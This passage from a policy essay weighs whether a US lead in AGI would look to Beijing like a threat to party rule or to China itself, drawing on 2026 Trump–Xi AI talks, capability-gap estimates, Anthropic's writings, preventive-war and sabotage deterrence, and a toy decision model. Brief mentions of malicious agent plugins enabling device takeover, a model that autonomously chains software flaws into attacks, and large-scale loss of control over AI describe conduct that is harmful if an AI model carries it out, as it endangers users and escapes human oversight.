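The ministry's 2026 warnings have been more technical. In March it published a safety manual for users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a person's computer. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) lists the dangers the ministry described, such as malicious plugins, stolen data and attackers taking over a device, all of which would worry any country's security services.

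In June the ministry warned about "relay services", which give people in China access to American models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Neither company officially serves users in mainland China, so developers there have turned to a thriving grey market. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), the ministry was concerned about leaks, breaches of privacy and data leaving the country without permission. The warning is one of the few official Chinese reactions to the strongest American models in 2026, and it focused mostly on the information Chinese users might give away.

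These warnings are weaker evidence than the content rules because the ministry's job is to find foreign threats, and it has reported them in many parts of daily life since opening the account in 2023. The 2025 warnings do fit the old fear of peaceful evolution, with AI as a new way to spread hostile ideas. In the white paper, the government likewise accuses "anti-China forces" abroad of promoting Western values to divide the country and start colour revolutions, but that passage does not mention AI. The party plainly fears both foreign subversion and some uses of AI, but it has published much less about an American plan to combine the two.

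### Chips, growth and weapons

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. These sessions are lectures followed by a speech from Xi, and officials learn what he wants from the published summaries. He said China had to "face disparities head-on", a fairly direct admission that it was behind, and to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He wanted AI to speed up scientific research and modernize old industries. He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans.

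The summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mainly about catching up in AI. It does not mention ideology, subversion or the party's hold on power, but Xi does ask for two kinds of control. He wants an "autonomously controllable" supply of hardware and software, so that foreigners cannot cut China off. He also wants to ensure the "controllability" of AI itself, which could mean keeping it under human control, party control or both.

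The Chinese text of the white paper contains a similar admission that foreigners still control some of the core technologies China needs. The English version leaves this out, along with a remark that the economic recovery is not yet secure. The government was apparently more willing to admit these weaknesses to its own officials and public than to foreign readers.

Chinese officers have also written about AI as a source of military power. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, describes how war would change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The article shows that the army allows public discussion of the subject, but it is not military doctrine.

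Most of this would make sense under any Chinese government. A democratic China with the same rivals would also want its own chips and would not want its army to fall behind. The party has an extra reason to care, because it relies on growth to justify its rule, but that reason also applies to its policies on housing and exports.

### Whether Beijing expects AGI

A US lead in AGI can alarm China's leaders only if they think AGI is possible and that the United States is close to it. The evidence is confusing, partly because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". In his newsletter High Capacity, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, examines a Beijing city plan that uses the term. He finds ordinary support for computing, data and applications, and no sign that officials expected AI to transform society. But many of China's technology founders, including DeepSeek's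 Liang Wenfeng, openly say they are trying to build AGI.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It says Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo assumed an ambition to build AGI, though he did not use the term, and it treats the April 2025 session as his next major statement. The paper infers a lot from general language. Xi could just as naturally want to "win superiority" in AI if he saw it as a very useful industrial technology.

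According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China, in both policy and practice, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. On this view, its value depends on how widely people use it, and being first to a particular breakthrough matters less. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly contrasts American companies' pursuit of AGI with Chinese companies' attention to efficiency and adoption. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

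However, the attention to efficiency is ambiguous. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had redesigned their models to use much less computing power and memory. Companies short of advanced chips would have to do this whatever they were trying to build.

Other Chinese scientists expect AGI but doubt that larger language models will produce it. They favour "embodied AI", which learns by acting in the physical world through robots, cars and factories. American Affairs notes that recent high-level documents, including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, mention the idea. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes one such effort, in which the city is deploying AI across its industry and services, partly as a route to general AI that would also reinforce the state's ideology. If Xi's advisers believe in this route, a new American chatbot may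 impress them less than people in Washington expect.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers four readings of China's aims and finds some truth in each. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. This seems a fair summary of the public evidence, but the private evidence could be different, since leaders who had begun to fear an American breakthrough would have good reason not to announce it.

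CNAS also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. The study lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects that follow from the others. Faster growth and new military capabilities belong with China's ordinary worries about power. Influence over information is most closely related to colour revolutions.

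Some Chinese specialists already think Washington is pursuing AGI as a national strategy. Lu Chuanying writes in China-US Focus that the United States has a strategy to lead in AGI, which Trump's first administration reinforced. Lu describes the Stargate project, a plan for very large data centres, as providing the computing power for the next generation of models. In a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao, Sun and colleagues discuss the two countries' different paths to AGI, military AI and disinformation. They mainly propose cooperation, and Xiao Qian calls AI safety an area where cooperation "still matters". These experts have contacts with officials on both sides, but they were writing partly for American readers before a summit and may have played down what worries China's leaders.

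### Trump, Xi and the talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks, according to CNAS. The two sides met in September during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had held one with China in Geneva in 2024.

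On 24 September Xi met Trump at the White House. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Xi said that both countries had strong AI and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to work together to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In the passages on AI, he did not complain about ideology or subversion. His tone was very different from the white paper's language about hostile Western forces, but leaders seldom make such accusations against their hosts.

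The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, US officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

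The announcements used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" and named the talks after it, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the Chinese wording shows that Beijing had not adopted his vocabulary, but not that it rejects the idea of superhuman AI.

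Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincerely worried about losing control of AI. But a country that is behind also gains from rules that slow the country ahead, so his position does not show whether he fears for the party, for China's power or for everyone's safety.

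The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a promise could lower the risk of an accidental war, but it would not narrow the gap in chips that Xi described to the Politburo. Washington had meanwhile imposed new limits on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected to strain relations.

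## Would a US lead in AGI look like a threat to party rule?

Any American lead in AGI would probably grow out of the lead that US companies already have in AI. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 a US government testing centre judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the gap at four months for Chinese models that anyone can download.

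The gap looks smaller when measured in test scores. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October and called it a record low. Estimates in percentages and in months can both be right, because a few per cent can take many months to make up when the top models score close together. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the number of months also depends on whether a Chinese model is compared with the nearest American model above it or the nearest one below.

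The US lead may now be growing. In November 2026, new US rules limited Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) links both steps to delays at Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects to take 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all access to overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the gap could be up to nine months.

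These measurements may overstate what China could do without American technology. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities Chinese companies develop with their own chips, talent and data from those they get through smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. Washington can try to cut off the American sources, so Beijing has to consider how large the gap would be without them.

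### A threat to party rule

The best case for this reading starts with what prominent Americans have written. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants democracies to help their intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people will find autocracy unacceptable once AI is powerful enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and try to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". Other countries could join if they rejected AI-powered repression, so China could join only if the party gave up some of its methods of control.

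Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the United States gains "significant leverage" to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing uses them for repression at home and hacking abroad. Anthropic names the Chinese Communist Party as the rival, says it has no wish to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and hopes for peaceful relations with China. It probably distinguished the party from the people to reassure Chinese readers. But official doctrine treats party, people and country as inseparable, so Chinese officials may find a text that separates them more alarming than one that simply calls China a rival.

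*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* goes well beyond anything in the Amodei essays. It imagines democracies with a monopoly on the most powerful AI offering to share its benefits with China if China ends aggression against its neighbours. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, letting citizens learn about democracy and build a movement for reform. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery argues that some Americans who talk about protecting freedom from China really want to stop the party from making itself impossible to overthrow. Panickssery finds the same idea in one ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an American AI lead creates interest in toppling the Chinese government.

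AGI could threaten the party's rule in several ways. An American system might write persuasive messages tailored to each of millions of Chinese people, or find a way past the censors. It might also break into the networks that the police use to watch for dissent. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Washington could also withhold AI that China needed for growth until the party loosened its control.

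But these American texts show only what a Chinese official could quote to argue that the party is in danger. Amodei does not make US policy, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. The president, who does make policy, has invited Xi to the White House and agreed to regular talks on AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development of AI and hoped it would bring a "renaissance of democracy and freedom". He also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry answered within days. Since that ministry handles trade, Beijing may have seen the essay mainly as an argument for export controls. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was also suspicious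 of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated pause, which it linked to the company's defence work, cybersecurity business and lobbying. Such suspicion is quite different from fear that Washington will use AI to bring down the party.

### A threat to the country

On the second reading, a US lead would look threatening even if the US had no plan to change China's government. Amodei describes powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each to work on weapons research, drones, military strategy and intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. An elected government in Beijing would find that prospect frightening too, especially if it also claimed Taiwan.

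RAND's Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that either the United States or China might fear economic, technological and military subjugation if it thought the other was about to build superintelligence. He adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. A different Chinese government would have most of the same fears.

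The size of the military danger depends partly on nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views about this. In that collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block its missiles, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, keep systems offline or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with an enormous lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Amodei is less sure, because AI might learn to find nuclear submarines or deceive the people who operate the weapons.

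If Fearon is right, the first reading becomes more plausible relative to the second. Nuclear weapons protect China from invasion, but they do little against propaganda or hacking, since no leader would start a nuclear war over a protest movement. Fearon expects AGI to make mass subversion easier. Every government would face that problem, but one that depends on controlling information would have more to lose.

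Beijing may not share his confidence. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Miles Brundage adds that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival could soon neutralize its nuclear forces.

### Neither kind of threat

China's leaders may not be very worried about AGI. Chan told Congress that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. If they think of AI as something like electricity, being eight months behind would matter little to them. They may also expect to catch up, as China Daily's figure of 3% suggests, or trust their controls on chatbots to keep hostile ideas out.

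Some American critics also doubt that a lead in AI models matters much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI would turn into military domination, and why it should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's confidence in its scenarios to religious faith.

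However, Chinese leaders' public calm is weak evidence that they are calm in private. Anthropic points out that those who call export controls futile are mostly Chinese officials and state media, while executives at Chinese AI companies complain about the chip shortage. A government that feared falling behind would have good reason to tell Washington that the controls were useless.

This reading could also soon be outdated. Amodei thinks a leading country may use each generation of AI to build the next and pull further ahead. In that case, a seven-month lead might become permanent, and leaders who had treated AI as ordinary technology would have to change their minds quickly.

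### What each reading predicts

Talks and heavy spending on AI are compatible with all three readings, so neither is much evidence of what Beijing fears. The details of the talks and the spending are more useful.

| Response | Threat to party rule | Threat to the country | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Seeks promises against subversion | Seeks limits on military AI, and access to chips | Discusses accidents and misuse without urgency |
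| AI development | Faster, under tighter political control | Faster, especially for the army and chip industry | Steady, with an emphasis on wide use |
| Sabotage | Against tools for subversion and hacking | Against leading companies, chips and data centres | Little beyond ordinary spying |
| Pressure on Taiwan | Only if it looks safe for the party at home | Rises as the military balance worsens | Follows events in Taipei and Washington |
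| Attack | Only if war looks safer for party rule than waiting | Only if the lead looks decisive and an attack could stop it | None |

China's behaviour so far fits the last two columns best. Xi wants China to make its own chips, and in the published accounts of his AI discussions with Trump, he did not ask for a promise that Washington would leave the party's rule alone. As far as anyone can tell, China's drills around Taiwan have mostly followed visits and speeches rather than new chip restrictions. Three US administrations have now restricted chip sales to China without provoking it to use force. But the measured US lead in AI was modest in those years, so China's restraint does not show how it would react to a much larger one.

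If Beijing demanded promises that the United States would not interfere in China's domestic politics, that would be the clearest sign that it was coming to see a US lead in AGI as a threat to party rule. Crackdowns at home would be harder to interpret, because the party censors AI whether or not it is worried about the United States.

### When fear for the party's rule would favour war

An invented example shows when insecurity would make leaders prefer war. Suppose China's leaders value waiting at 30 and fighting at 20, and losing power would lower either value by 40. Let q be the probability that party rule ends if they wait, and r the probability that it ends if they fight. Waiting is worth 30 − 40q and fighting is worth 20 − 40r, so fighting is better only if q exceeds r by more than 0.25.

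Suppose leaders think the American lead gives the party an even chance of losing power, so q is 0.5. If war carries only a small risk to the party, with r at 0.1, waiting is worth 10 and fighting 16, so they fight. If r is 0.4, fighting is worth only 4, so they wait. They fear the American lead equally in both cases, but they wait in the second because the war itself is more dangerous to the party.

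A threat to the country, by contrast, directly lowers the value of waiting. Suppose the American lead cut that value from 30 to 15, but war and waiting were equally safe for the party. Fighting, valued at 20, would then be better for any Chinese government with the same prospects.

These numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison between q and r is useful. Whether Beijing would fight depends not only on whether a US lead might endanger the party, but also on whether fighting would be any safer. A failed invasion of Taiwan could bring down the party, and a missile attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war, so r is probably high for large attacks. Covert sabotage carries much less risk, so insecure leaders might choose it even if they would never choose war.

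### Preventive war and sabotage

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash that became a RAND study, examines whether a country might go to war to gain AGI's advantages or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead.

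The study is about the balance of power, so it best fits the second reading. Leaders who doubt that AGI will bring explosive growth have little reason to attack. Chinese officials who think of AI as a general-purpose technology do not seem to hold even the first of these beliefs. This is probably the best reason to think the risk of a preventive attack is low for now.

Jack Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that telling leaders how much AGI could change the world may make them more willing to attack a rival over it, though he thinks most people would still rather inform them. American speeches about permanent dominance may have the same effect on Chinese leaders.

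Uncertainty might make preventive action more tempting, but it might also deter leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is, according to a summary posted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Sarah Kreps thinks that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous part of the race, and that faster, more open development might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. On the first reading of Beijing's fears, Kreps's worry seems especially relevant, because the party has long looked for foreign plots and would have more time to suspect one.

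"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability. It calls the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and compares it to mutually assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, if one country made an aggressive bid to dominate AI by itself, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no country would try.

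*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025) examines the proposal and its consequences for policy. One difficulty is that a bid for AI dominance is harder to detect than a nuclear attack, because it looks much like ordinary commercial research. A rival would have to guess when the bid had begun and act in time, and a wrong guess would start the conflict the policy was meant to prevent. Mueller also warns, in his own chapter, that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination, which makes it harder to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation.

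If Beijing feared for the party's rule, MAIM would have a further problem, because each side could think the other had broken the rules. Anthropic writes of a chance to "lock in" an American lead, and Chinese leaders might see that as the kind of bid that justifies sabotage. American officials would probably see the same policy as ordinary export control.

Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes that the United States make itself harder to hurt and better able to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A United States that could live with a Chinese AGI would have less need to prevent one by force, or to seek the kind of dominance that might frighten the party.

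A US lead in AGI is more likely to speed up the race than to cause war or even sabotage. RAND has published a mathematical model in which each country weighs the advantage of being first against the risks when deciding whether to speed up its work on AGI. If China saw either kind of threat, it would have more reason to speed up, even if it worried about losing control of the technology.

### Help for the party, or pressure on it

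The United States could offer the party help with governing, as some of China's neighbours did in the border settlements. It could sell China more chips, which would support growth, or share information about criminals and terrorists who use AI. It could also promise not to build tools for getting around Chinese censorship.

Those who most want an American lead oppose much of this. Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, because he thinks the party would use the chips to build a totalitarian state. Nepal could let Chinese troops chase Tibetan rebels without having to defend how China governed Tibet, but an American president who made it easier for Beijing to censor its people would face fierce opposition in Congress. Some cooperation against the misuse of AI is easier, because both governments want to stop terrorists from making biological weapons,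 but it would do little to secure the party's rule.

The party is more likely to think Washington is exploiting China's difficulties if new restrictions arrive during them. The rules of November 2026 came a few weeks after Xi expelled two of his top generals from the party. Nothing suggests that Washington timed the rules to exploit the expulsions, and Trump was in Shenzhen for a summit that same month. But Anthropic's talk of a window of opportunity sounds like an argument for pressing an advantage while it lasts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American efforts to slow China's AI could trigger a conflict, though it has to explain why they haven't so far.

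The contrast between India and China's other neighbours in 1962 suggests that tighter chip controls are less dangerous when Washington also offers talks, as it did in 2026. It does not show that the controls are harmless, or that they would lead to war if talks stopped.

### Where the history is a poor guide

An AI lead can't be divided between two countries like the territory at issue in most of China's past disputes. China and the United States could agree to limit computing power or the pace of developing new models, but Beijing would have to trust Washington's reports about work inside private companies. China also has no equivalent of a disputed island that it could seize to show resolve without attacking the United States itself. Taiwan may be the closest equivalent, because its chipmaker TSMC is vital to American AI, but a war there would endanger much more than the chip supply.

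The United States also has a large nuclear arsenal, whereas India and Vietnam had no nuclear weapons when they fought China. The 1969 ambush shows that Beijing will sometimes use force against a nuclear power, but attacking a data centre in Texas would carry a much higher risk of nuclear retaliation than fighting over a river island.

Finally, a lead in AI is hard to observe, unlike the Indian posts that Chinese scouts could count in 1962. Current estimates of the US lead range from a few months to most of a year, and companies may be testing much stronger systems that outsiders haven't seen. Beijing might learn of an American breakthrough too late to react, or react to one that hadn't happened, much as it prepared in 1969 for a Soviet nuclear attack that never came.

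Chinese leaders might also have less time to decide whether to use force. China spent months warning India and planning the war. If a few months of AI research could produce a decisive advantage, leaders would have to choose before they had worked out what the Americans could do.

### Promises not to overthrow the party

If Beijing did fear for the party's rule, Washington could promise not to use AI to bring the party down. The example above, where waiting is worth 10 and fighting 16, shows why that might matter. Suppose Washington offers the promise as part of an agreement that also requires a concession from China. The agreement is then worth 25 instead of 30, before counting any risk to the party. If the promise cuts that risk from 0.5 to 0.1, the agreement is worth 25 minus 4, or 21, and China's leaders should accept it. If they expect Washington to break its word and put the risk at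 0.4, the agreement is worth 25 minus 16, or 9, and fighting still looks better.

American promises about Taiwan helped calm Beijing in 1962, 1999 and 2002. They concerned particular acts, and China could soon see whether Washington was keeping them. A promise not to subvert the party would be harder to check, because intelligence services do such work in secret. Beijing has also blamed foreign governments for protests that Chinese people organized themselves, so the next large protest might convince some officials that Washington had lied.

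An AGI lead would make the promise more important but less credible. A much stronger United States would have less to lose by breaking it, and a later president could withdraw it. Members of Congress and the heads of AI companies would also keep saying what they thought about the party, and Beijing might take their statements as the real US policy.

Narrower promises have a better chance. The two governments could agree not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems, and perhaps not against power grids or banks. Both would have good reason to keep such an agreement, since both are vulnerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work, because military and civilian AI are often the same software and inspectors would have to see both countries' secrets. They propose that leading states and companies adopt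 common standards, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks, that would make military systems easier to recognize. These standards could help with weapons, but they might not help with influence campaigns, which could run on the same models people use to write emails.

Washington could make a promise more believable by giving something up, perhaps by sharing some AI technology or slowing its own development. Mueller lists technology sharing and greater openness among the ways to make an attack less attractive. But an offer of restraint can easily fail to reassure, as the dispute over *We Must Pace the Frontier* shows. Beijing should have welcomed Amodei's call for American companies to slow down, but he also wanted to keep chips from China so that it could not catch up in the meantime. A slowdown that was certain to leave China behind would do little to reassure a party worried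 about what the United States might do with its lead.
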